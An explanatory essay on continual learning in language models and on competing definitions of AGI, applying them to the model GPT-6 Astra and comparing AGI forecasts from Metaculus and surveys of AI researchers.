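Suppose a furniture wholesaler gives a language model a job in its accounts department. On the first morning, the manager explains that one supplier, unlike the others, includes tax in its prices. Over the month, the model has to learn hundreds of facts like this and develop a feel for which invoices look wrong. It could do this in four ways.

**Within its current context**, the model keeps the manager's explanation word for word, along with every invoice it has seen, and can use all of this immediately. But if the context holds a million tokens and each day's work takes up 100,000, it is full after ten working days. If someone starts a new session before then, the model loses everything. Long contexts are also expensive. Baseten (2026), a company that runs AI models for businesses, says the working memory they require grows with every token and can soon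 exceed the memory needed for the weights.

A model can keep learning through **notes or a memory store**. For example, it writes "this supplier's prices include tax" in a file and looks it up when the next invoice arrives. The note can last for years, and a different model could use it too. But the model loses anything it didn't write down, including what is hard to put into words, such as its feel for suspicious invoices. It also has to recognize when a note is relevant, and somebody has to correct the note if the supplier stops including tax.

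A model can keep working after its context fills up if the harness compresses its history, for example by replacing the first ten days with a summary of a few pages. This preserves the general course of the work as long as each new summary includes the old one, but every round loses details. If each round keeps 90% of the details that will matter later, less than half of the first batch is left after seven rounds. Some methods compress a long text into a small trained add-on to the model instead of a written summary, which takes less memory but can also lose details.

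The wholesaler could have a developer **change the model's weights** by training it further on the month's work. The model would then know about the supplier in every new session without looking anything up, and might also acquire the feel for invoices. The change lasts until later training overwrites it. But the model may lose exact figures and older skills because of catastrophic forgetting. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) also observes that safety reviews, benchmark reports and outside approvals refer to one set of weights, so they no longer apply once the weights change.

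*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) describes learning of this kind with a single formula, which in the notation used here is

(w′, s′) = U(w, s, e).

Here e is the new experience, s is whatever the harness stores outside the weights, and U is the procedure that updates both the weights and s. A frozen model's weights don't change (w′ = w), so the system retains a lesson after the session only if it is stored in s.

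### Teaching a model twenty facts

A small language model has trouble learning even twenty new facts in its weights, which a new employee could easily learn in a morning. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) invented facts such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C" and trained a model with 4 billion weights on them one at a time. They then asked it questions that required using the facts, such as how to make solid Zorvathine liquid.

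After learning the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen when training repeated each fact in the same two formats. It answered 46% correctly when training used 24 varied examples per fact, including paraphrases, questions and consequences. The original model scored 91% with the relevant fact in its prompt, though the marking was slightly more lenient.

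Another experiment shows what causes the forgetting. The researchers taught the model one fact and then ten more, and varied the training for the first fact and for the later ten separately. The table gives the share of questions about the first fact that the model still answered correctly.

| How the model learned the first fact | Later facts repeated | Later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
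| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

So whether the model remembered the first fact depended much more on how the researchers taught the later facts than on how well they had taught the first. Forgotten facts were still partly in the weights, although the model could no longer use them. In 54 cases where the model failed every question about a fact, it typically still kept about 69% of the increase in probability that training had given to the sentence stating that fact.

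### No method does everything

Facts also change, and a method that protects old knowledge can make that knowledge harder to correct. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on one model with 8 billion weights. Some methods rewrite the model's instructions, some change its weights and some compress its context.

In one test the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, then biology. A method that repeatedly improves the model's written instructions raised its finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of the gain disappeared after the biology stage, so instructions can evidently be overwritten just as weights can. Only a method called SDFT, which trains the model while pulling it toward its own earlier answers, left it at or above its starting score in all three subjects.

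The researchers then gave the model facts from Wikipedia that had changed from month to month. SDFT did badly, and its score on facts that had *not* changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, apparently because it mixed new information with old. Reinforcement learning handled the changes better but did poorly at predicting share prices from annual reports, where a reward often reflects luck. The accounts model would need to do all of these things in the same month, without being told which kind of change it was facing.

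Other recent methods look more promising. Inc. Russia reports on Synapse, a system from Georgia Tech that uses one language model to write practice articles and questions for another. The researchers tested it on invented events from the 2030s, so the answers could not have been in the models' earlier training data. One model scored 79% after this training, compared with 54% for an alternative method. Looking up exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed, in a database still worked better, as it does for people.

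Google researchers have tried to copy another human habit. In Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, the aim is to move what a model picks up in context into its long-term weights. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* explains the procedure:

1. While "awake", the model holds new information in fast, short-term components.
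2. When it "sleeps", it stops taking input and transfers this information to slower components. It uses fresh weights for the purpose, so it doesn't have to write over old ones.
3. It then "dreams", generating practice examples that mix knowledge from different fields, and trains on the most useful ones.

A model that learned to translate several unfamiliar languages this way, one after another, still translated the earlier ones almost as well as before. Continual learning needs results like this, but a handful of languages is much less varied than the work in a job. People also set the training rules, so the model doesn't decide for itself how to learn.

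A model can edit its own weights without keeping what it learns. In November 2026 researchers at the University of Illinois and elsewhere let a model with 27 billion weights edit them, and its best edit raised its score on math problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). But every session started again from the original weights, so the gains did not build up as they do when an employee learns a job.

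Nearly all of these experiments used small models, and it isn't clear that larger ones will do better. *CLaaS* (2026) cites evidence that forgetting gets worse as language models grow. Its remedy is to keep rehearsing past experience, which requires storing that experience. Baseten argues that remembering gets harder as the range of things to remember grows, and concludes that continual learning is inseparable from specialization. Baseten serves custom models, so it has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but if it is right, the demand for endless learning conflicts with the demand for breadth.

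### How well do notes work?

Companies can avoid most of these problems by leaving the weights fixed and letting the model keep notes. *Continual Learning Exam* tests how well this works. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 series of five assignments. Each series is set in one job, and later assignments build on experience from earlier ones. An agent must pass each assignment to reach the next, and it can carry memories and skills forward while its weights stay fixed.

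The best agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and completed all five in 23.3% of the series, even with feedback and a second try after each failure. These totals don't measure how much the agent learned. An agent that learned nothing but had a 76% chance of passing each level it reached would do nearly the same, passing about 47% of all levels and completing about 25% of the series. A better measure would compare the same agent with and without its notes.

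Some studies do make that comparison. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, an agent had to carry out chains of actions in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. Keeping a playbook of lessons raised its success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%, but the agent rarely completed ten-step chains either way. The benefit can also be erratic. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), the model Mistral Large failed one task all four times by itself and passed it three times with a memory store, but it still could not do many other tasks.

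Notes about failures seem to be the least useful. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) finds that agents can learn from a failure how to fix that task, but the lesson rarely helps with new ones. Records of successful attempts help much more. The finding about failures supports Tworek's worry, since the accounts model might correct an invoice after a complaint and then make the same kind of mistake with another supplier.

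A second agent can also do some of the learning. In *AutoOnboarder*, Arora and Liu (2026) used a coding agent to prepare another agent for a job. Using tens of examples, the coding agent chose a model and rewrote its instructions and harness. The resulting agents could match a standard commercial model at up to 29 times lower cost, though the results varied a lot between attempts. The ability to adapt then belongs to the coding agent as well as the agent it prepares, as in Drexler's collection of services.

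All of these results could overstate learning if the model already knew the job. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) points out that many tests use familiar settings whose rules may be in the training data. An agent that seems to learn bookkeeping from its notes may be recalling what it learned in training.

### Could notes ever be enough?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that notes can't replace changes to a model's weights. In the discussion of his post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he imagines a language model trained on data with every trace of linear algebra removed, then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context. He strongly predicts that the model couldn't solve hard problems that aren't in the books and develop the subject further.

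His argument starts from the way a model produces each token, by passing its input once through a fixed stack of layers. In linear algebra, you can't understand eigenvectors before you understand matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication before matrices. Byrnes argues that there are more of these steps than a model can work through in one pass. The model can write notes, but its weights haven't changed, so on the next pass it can't understand the notes any better than the textbooks. A student who reads the same books for a month changes her brain as she goes. If she could send her notes back in time to herself on the first day, they wouldn't save her much work.

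Another participant replied that a model can use notes to build on more concepts. Once it has worked out what a matrix is, it can write an explanation suited to how it processes text. On later passes, its early layers can process that explanation quickly, which leaves the remaining layers for the next concept. The stored results of reading the explanation then serve much the same purpose as updated weights. Developers could also train a model to write notes that help it. Byrnes answered that such notes only make the textbook longer, and that no textbook is good enough.

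Both agreed that the models of early 2026 would fail the experiment. They disagreed about whether larger models trained in much the same way could eventually pass it.

The reply seems right that nothing rules this out in principle. Byrnes concedes that a model with a scratchpad could carry out any computation, but he doubts that it could *understand* a new field that way. Later results have made the strongest form of his position harder to defend. Astra mastered ARC-AGI-3 with only its own notes and reasoning, though those games involve a few simple rules rather than many concepts that build on one another. The Navier–Stokes agents went much deeper, but their training data presumably contained plenty of fluid mechanics, and their weights changed partway through.

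The participant also argued that AI may not need to learn anything so deep after training, because it has already learned so much. This could well be true of accounts work, where a new employee mostly needs facts and habits that could be written on one page.

Another commenter suggested looking at a series of models instead of a single one. ChatGPT as a product has learned a great deal since 2022, because its developers keep training new versions on the old ones' mistakes. If "the system" includes those developers, it already learns continually. But that definition credits the machine with human work, just as counting Deep Blue's engineers as part of Deep Blue would.

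### How it works or what it can do

This argument reflects a broader one about whether to define AGI by its internal workings or by its abilities. People who prefer to define it by its internal workings sometimes compare current AI to an approximation of a mathematical function. For example, x − x³/6 is close to sin x when x is small, so someone who checked only small values could easily mistake one for the other. At x = 0.5 both are about 0.479, but at x = 5 sin x is about −0.96 and the approximation gives −15.8.

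On this view, people use something like the correct algorithm for general intelligence, while a language model only imitates that algorithm's results over a limited range. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus similarly argue in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people who say AGI has arrived confuse statistical approximation with intelligence.

The opposing view is that AGI matters because of its effects, so a system that can transform the world counts as AGI however it works. One version would include any software that could wipe out humanity even if people resisted. This is too broad, since a program that steers an asteroid into the Earth might qualify. A definition based on abilities has to require a wide range of them as well as a large effect. Defenders can also argue that a frozen model, even if it only approximates AGI, may be able to design and train a successor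 that keeps learning. Its own inability to keep learning might then not matter for long.

There may also be no single correct algorithm to approximate. Human brains are messy too, and many kinds of learner could be general to different degrees. But the comparison with sin x still implies that an approximation should break down when used too far from what it was built on. A frozen model should therefore do worse than a person when a task lasts long enough or depends on enough new concepts, even if it does better on everything shorter and more familiar.

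Byrnes's experiment could test this if researchers added two comparisons. They would train one model without linear algebra and make two copies. The first copy's weights would stay fixed, and it would get the textbooks, unlimited notes and plenty of time. They would train the second copy further on the same textbooks. A third model of the same size, whose original training included linear algebra, would show what score to expect. The researchers would then test all three on problems that go well beyond the textbooks.

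| Copy with notes | Copy with changed weights | What the result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the third model | Either result | Frozen weights don't prevent deep learning |
| Fails | Matches the third model | New concepts have to enter the weights |
| Fails | Fails | The learning algorithm itself is too weak, as Bach suspects |

A workplace test would take longer but would show more about jobs. The wholesaler could give a person, a frozen model with notes, and a model whose weights change a year of unfamiliar work in which each month builds on the last. If the frozen model kept improving as fast as the person, its fixed weights would be a poor reason to deny that it was an AGI. If it leveled off after a few months while the others kept improving, Goertzel would be right that it lacked something a general intelligence needs.

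## One model judged by each definition

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Some people soon called it AGI, others called it "barely competent" AGI, and others said it wasn't AGI at all. They were mostly looking at the same launch results from OpenAI and tests from ARC Prize. Nobody had given the model a year of unfamiliar work to see whether it kept improving.

### What Brockman and Huang claimed

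OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*. But Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman left users to decide for themselves.

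He has described AGI in at least three ways:

- Before Astra, he said OpenAI was "70 to 80% there". He expected an AI that would still be uneven but could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*.
- At the launch, he connected the "AGI era" to Astra's ability to operate ordinary software as a person does, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports.
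- In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said the real question is whether a system can learn from you and adapt to your needs. He considers it a detail whether its memory is in the weights or in notes.

Astra doesn't seem to meet the standard of being able to do almost any computer task. OpenAI reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use and gives credit for partly finished tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests multi-step workflows.

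Astra comes closer to the standard in the interview. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, it can keep notes when its context fills up and search what it saw earlier. But OpenAI's launch results don't include a test of whether Astra gets better at one person's work over several months.

Brockman was also less definite in the interview than at the launch. He said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would probably cross "most people's AGI threshold". He recalled that Alan Turing, in his 1950 paper, proposed a test instead of defining intelligence. Brockman offers neither a definition nor a test.

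Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote "AGI has arrived" on X on September 6 but didn't define AGI. Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that Huang credited 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, after deleting a post that said 300,000.

Huang had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March that AGI was here. Fridman had described AGI as a system that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. According to *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* (Jacobs, 2026), Huang's answer relied on a loophole: "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." He had in mind an app that becomes popular for a few months and then dies. He put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

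Astra remains untested against even that low standard. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that the idea is hypothetical until one person with an AI model, or an agent alone, builds such a business. One hit app would also be poor evidence of generality, since success takes luck and might need only a few skills.

Both men's companies benefit if people believe them. Nvidia sells the chips, and OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Information Age. That is a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't make them false. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also said it was "sort of" here.

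### The AGI Society's review

On September 10 the AGI Society, a researchers' association, published a review of both claims. Since neither man had named a definition or a test, the society collected tests that researchers had proposed over the decades and looked for Astra's results on them.

It found direct results for ARC-AGI-3 and for many tests of reasoning, programming, science and office work. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of math problems, but 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects.

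The review had results only from earlier GPT models for two of the best-known tests, the Turing test (originally the Imitation Game) and the Lovelace Test. To pass the Lovelace Test, a system has to create something that its designers can't explain from how they built it. Astra could probably match its predecessors on both tests, but developers change a model's training between versions, so it would be better to test Astra itself.

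The review also says that nobody has directly tested Astra on some other proposed aspects of general intelligence. The tests it collected include the Coffee Test, which requires making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the Robot Student Test, which requires attending university. OpenAI's launch results include no comparable tests.

According to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology publication, the AGI Society concluded that the published evidence doesn't yet justify saying that Astra has reached AGI. The society treated a missing test as missing evidence rather than a failure, which seems right. But running every test might not settle the question, because a model could pass the Imitation Game and fail the Coffee Test, and someone would still have to decide which matters more.

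### Forrester says yes, Marcus says no

Forrester, a firm that advises businesses on technology, had published its criteria 13 months earlier. It defined AGI as software that autonomously pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, working with people and machines, and building its own tools. In Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, its analysts judge Astra on each of these abilities:

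- **Tool-building:** Astra clearly passes, because it wrote its own software while playing unfamiliar games. ARC Prize describes a maze game with guards, for which Astra wrote programs to find routes, handle combat, predict patrols and check its predictions against the game. (Astra did this in a separate setup that let it run code, not in the runs that produced its official scores.)
- **Learning:** Astra barely passes, because what it learns "dies with the run".
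- **Collaboration:** This is the weakest of the three. Current models can clarify a goal by asking questions, though unreliably, but they don't adapt to someone's preferences over months.

So Forrester and Brockman both say AGI is here, but Forrester finds Astra weakest at something close to what Brockman considers the real question.

Forrester's verdict also depends on calling the first of four stages AGI. A system at this stage works within a specific domain under close supervision, which is hard to reconcile with Forrester's own definition of AGI as autonomous and able to work across domains. (This "competent AGI" is also much less demanding than DeepMind's level of the same name.)

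Astra also impressed Gary Marcus. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he welcomed its use of explicit written rules for each game, an approach he had promoted for years. He thought the key question was how robust this ability is, and he expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks. After Huang's post, he complained of "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester).

Marcus wants to see Astra try ten tasks from a bet he made in 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. Both regard success on eight of them as strong evidence of generality. The tasks include writing an Oscar-caliber screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a movie and mastering a new video game within hours. On the day Astra launched, Marcus knew of no AI that had done any of the ten.

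Forrester objects that several of these tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. That is fair for the screenplay, which few well-educated adults could write, but not for laughing at the right moments, which most people do without trying. Instead of the bet, Marcus could also use the AGI score he helped Hendrycks and colleagues design to reach his verdict.

Two Australian researchers told Information Age that they doubt the claim. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he was confident people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney said there is no stable definition to judge Astra against, an objection that would presumably hold even if Astra passed every test an eight-year-old could.

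### Fourteen verdicts

The table applies the main definitions from the earlier sections to Astra as OpenAI released it in September. "Untested" includes cases where a measure has no pass mark.

| Definition | Test it implies | Evidence on GPT-6 Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Earn rewards in all computable environments | Nobody can calculate the score, and there is no pass mark | Untested |
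| One-algorithm generality | Train from scratch on very different tasks with the same method | OpenAI keeps the model's design private, so outsiders can't try | Untested |
| Efficient learning (ARC Prize) | Learn any skill people can, as efficiently as they do | Beat the human baseline on short games when it kept its reasoning; no results for skills that take years | Untested beyond short games |
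| One-brain generality | Handle many tasks with one trained model | Does legal work, programming, mathematics and games | Met |
| General-purpose model (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Take on new information tasks from a description | Does much more than the 2023 models they already called AGI | Met |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Match the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks | Excellent at some tasks, but no comparison with skilled adults across most of them | Untested |
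| Ten-faculty profile (Burnell and colleagues) | Compare with a sample of adults on ten faculties | Several faculties lack good tests, and there is no pass mark | Untested |
| AGI score (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Get full marks in ten domains | No official score, but it doesn't store new memories in its weights | Almost certainly unmet |
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | Survive months of searching for a typical task it can't do | No results from such a search; Walsh expects it to fail | Untested |
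| OpenAI's charter | Outperform people at most valuable work, with high autonomy | 41.4% on AutomationBench; Epoch AI's staff tasks all needed revision; no physical work | Unmet |
| Employment test (Nilsson) | Do the jobs people are ordinarily paid for | Does parts of many office jobs, but no physical ones | Unmet |
| Patchwork AGI (Tomašev and colleagues) | Form a network that solves problems its members can't | The definition applies to networks, and the launch results are for one model | Untested |
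| Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (Goldfeder and colleagues) | Learn to beat people at any human task, and learn useful tasks they can't do | Learns small games quickly; no evidence for most other tasks | Untested |
| Continual learner (Goertzel) | Keep learning after release | Fixed weights, but it can keep notes | Unmet, unless notes count |

The verdict on the charter's definition is fairly firm because Astra would have to improve greatly at both office work and physical work to meet it. The verdict on "Competent AGI" seems most likely to change to "met" if someone ran the test. However, Astra's mistakes at Epoch AI show that a model can do very well on short tests and still produce work that a manager would send back.

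The one-brain verdict relies on Astra's observable behavior because outsiders can't inspect its design. Astra's gap in memory is easier to see. Its training knowledge ends on April 30, 2026, according to ynet's *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת*, an Israeli report on the launch, so it has no information about its own release unless it looks it up or someone supplies it.

Almost none of these definitions support the claim that AGI arrived with Astra. Earlier models met the two definitions that Astra meets, so by those definitions AGI arrived years ago. ARC Prize's definition comes closest to supporting the claim, because Astra was the first model to match people at learning ARC Prize's games, but the organization doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

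Astra didn't lead on every broad test either. In OpenAI's own comparison, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% to Astra's 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, and 65.7 to 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. Anyone who calls Astra AGI because of its breadth should probably call Fable 5.1 AGI too.

The newer models' results strengthen the evidence in ARC Prize's row but don't change the verdict, because the models played the same short games. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon also scored close to 100% with their reasoning preserved, so Astra's success was not limited to one model. Claude Fable 5.2 did much better than Astra in the standard harness, so the objection that success depends on a special harness is getting weaker.

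### Disagreements about facts and about the word

If everyone watched Astra work for a year and agreed on exactly what it did, some of the disputes would end, and the rest would be about what to call it.

Forrester and Marcus would probably still disagree, because they differ mainly on whether a system with Astra's limits should be called artificial general intelligence. Forrester already accepts that Astra forgets what it learns and needs close supervision, and Marcus accepts that it is a real advance.

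Walsh's prediction and Marcus's question about robustness are both empirical. Anyone with access to Astra and an eight-year-old could test Walsh's prediction. Evidence from Epoch AI suggests that Marcus's worry is justified for office work, at least when nobody checks the results.

An example from the economist Basil Halperin is not evidence about Astra, because it involved GPT-5.6. Halperin told Roytburg that current models are astounding but "absolutely" not AGI, and described asking GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to watch over it for three hours.

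A day after the launch, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that OpenAI had changed several of its published results. Her launch article gives Astra 66% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness, while ARC Prize gives 62.7%. The difference is too small to change any verdict in the table.

The dispute about notes is partly about facts and partly about what counts as learning. If a year-long trial showed that Astra kept improving at a job using only its notes, Brockman would say that it learns, but Goertzel could still say that only the notes had changed.

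Investors seem to have cared more about the model than about the label. On the first trading day after Huang's post, shares in CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI companies, rose 15%, while Nvidia's fell 2%. Luria attributed this to Astra putting OpenAI back in the lead, which helped the companies most dependent on it.

### Which advances count as progress?

The definitions also disagree about which kinds of work bring AGI closer.

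| Advance | Counts as progress for | Doesn't count for |
|---|---|---|
| A training method that needs less data | Universal intelligence and Chollet's measure, if the method also works on unfamiliar tasks, because they value learning itself | Definitions that judge the finished system, until someone uses the method to train a better one |
| One model absorbs another's skills | One-brain generality, because one model now does the work of two | OpenAI's charter and patchwork AGI, because the two models could already do the work between them |
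| Durable memory | Continual learning, the AGI score and paid work, because many jobs build on earlier months | One-brain generality, because it allows a model to stop learning |
| A solved mathematical problem | OpenAI's charter, very slightly, because mathematical research is paid work | The AGI score, because GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics |
| More paid tasks completed | OpenAI's charter and the employment test, because they measure work | Chollet's measure, if developers simply trained the model on those tasks |

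Mathematicians had proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 240 apart, and OpenAI says Astra helped reduce this to 186. Neither this result nor the Navier–Stokes proof, which a different model found, would add a point to the AGI score, but remembering yesterday's conversation could add several. Hendrycks and colleagues are measuring whether a system has the abilities of an educated adult, and solving famous open problems isn't one of them.

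OpenAI's aims don't quite match its charter. Brockman told Stratechery that the company wants to build "one AGI, one system, one unified stack" for both personal life and work. Under the charter's definition of AGI, merging two products into one is progress only if the result does more work or needs less supervision.

He also said that during 2026 OpenAI's staff had painstakingly written instructions to show its models the right way to do various tasks. Some of these instructions now make Astra perform worse, because it finds better methods without them. An employer would notice only the better work, but on Chollet's view it also matters that less of the skill came from people.

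## How the definition changes the forecast

If people can't agree whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI, they can't agree whether someone who predicted AGI for 2026 was right. A date means little unless the forecaster names a test and says who will judge the result. "AGI by 2030" could be a forecast about exam scores, office jobs or robots, and one person could sensibly give a different date for each.

Definitions don't explain all the disagreement about timing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, observes that people in the same organizations who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about it. But it is hard to tell how much they really disagree unless they are all forecasting the same thing.

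### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts and earn points for accuracy, asks separately about "weakly general AI" and "general AI". An older version of the first question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, requires a system to do four things:

- Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots.
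- Score at least 90% on a Winograd test, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to.
- Reach the 75th percentile of students on the math section of the SAT, working from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- Learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

The criteria for "general AI" are stricter. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a copy of the question on a betting site, requires a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose the machine and can send it text, images and audio. The system must also answer exam questions in dozens of subjects, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and control a robot that assembles a complicated model car.

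These were the forecasts on Metaculus in the second half of 2026, before several forecasters shortened their timelines in November:

| Question | Median date | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | September 3, 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| General AI | November 8, 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

So "the Metaculus date for AGI" can differ by three years depending on which question someone quotes.

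Both questions require "a single unified software system". For the weaker one, Metaculus says the system must not be "cobbled together as a set of sub-systems specialized to tasks like the above". It should be able, for example, to explain how it solved an SAT problem or describe what is happening while it plays the game.

Suppose a company connects a chatbot, a math program and a game-playing program through a dispatcher, and together they meet all four criteria in 2027. OpenAI's charter doesn't exclude such a collection, but the Metaculus question does, because it requires a single system. If the company then needs until 2029 to build one system that meets all four criteria, that requirement alone delays the Metaculus date for AGI by two years.

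The clause therefore makes the forecast depend on something very close to one-brain generality. The match isn't exact, because the clause concerns how integrated the system is and doesn't mention weights. A language model that calls a separately trained game player and comments on the game would be a borderline case. In a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. In Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one bettor cited the clause, along with *Montezuma's Revenge*, as a reason to bet against.

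The limits on SAT exams and hours of play come closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence, since they restrict how much practice a system may have. But current models trained on much of the internet have probably seen more than ten SAT exams, so they could answer every question correctly and still fail the criterion as written.

Such details may help explain why the forecast date for weakly general AI has moved later even though AI has improved so much. In mid-2023 forecasters expected it in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. The newer date is 20 months later.

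Requiring a system to meet four criteria also tends to push the forecast date later. If a system has an 80% chance of meeting each criterion by 2027, and those chances are independent, its chance of meeting all four is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If a system that meets one criterion always meets the others, the chance is still 80%. The real chance is probably between the two.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a careers charity's review of expert forecasts, argues that Metaculus's definition is both too strict and too lax. It requires robotics, which currently lags behind other skills, but it doesn't require long projects or new scientific ideas. A system could therefore meet it without being able to do most remote jobs.

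Changes in a forecast are more informative when the question stays the same. Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, and the median for "general AI" has since moved to 2030. Either people changed their minds or different people started forecasting.

### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, shows that two questions can produce very different dates even when they seem to mean almost the same thing. The survey asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. It told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption.

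| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

Grace and colleagues arrived at 2047 and 2116 by fitting a probability curve to each person's answers, averaging the curves and finding the year in which the average reached 50%. People often call these years median answers, but neither is the answer of the researcher in the middle.

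The 69-year gap seems to go in the wrong direction. If a machine can do every task in a surgeon's job better and more cheaply than a surgeon, it can presumably do the job. Machines should then be able to work in every occupation no later than they can do every task. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had the same kind of gap, so it is unlikely to be a fluke.

Grace and colleagues don't know what caused it, but they suggest several possibilities:

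- It could be a framing effect, in which different wordings of the same question lead people to different answers.
- Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- People who got the question about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have made full automation seem further away.
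- Some people may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".
- Some may have forecast when employers would actually replace people, despite the instruction to ignore adoption.

The last mistake is easy to make. Sarma and colleagues describe the question about occupations as requiring economic deployment, but the question's wording rules out that requirement.

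The format of the question also affected the forecasts. Half the researchers gave a year for each of three probabilities, and the other half gave a probability for each of three years. For every task, the first group's 50% date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34, even though the definition was the same.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, finds that people have quoted the date for tasks (2047) far more often than the date for occupations (2116). Readers who see only the first date will think researchers expected full automation much sooner than they would if they saw only the second. Adamczewski combines the two questions and takes the median of the curves instead of their mean, which gives a 50% date of 2073. He recommends quoting a range instead of a single date, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

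The range summarizes the researchers' uncertainty better, but combining the questions makes it less clear what event they were forecasting. A single date can also hide disagreement among them. Adamczewski found that when asked whether machines would be able to do every occupation by 2080 or 2100, one large group gave probabilities near 0% and another gave probabilities near 100%, so an average near the middle would match almost nobody's forecast.

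These forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023 the researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, but OpenAI's agents solved one within three years.

No later edition seems to have come out. In July 2025 Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that the 2024 results "should be out soon". The peer-reviewed version of the 2023 survey (Grace, Korzekwa et al.) gives the same dates as before.

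### A newer panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that a different group of experts made in April and May 2026. For this panel, AGI means a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

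The panelists forecast when more than half of them would agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it did, a median year of 2050. Superforecasters, who have excellent records on shorter-term questions, gave a median of 2047.

The experts' estimates of a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065 are conditional, which a headline such as "experts expect AGI by 2050" would leave out. The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%, in roughly 2057.

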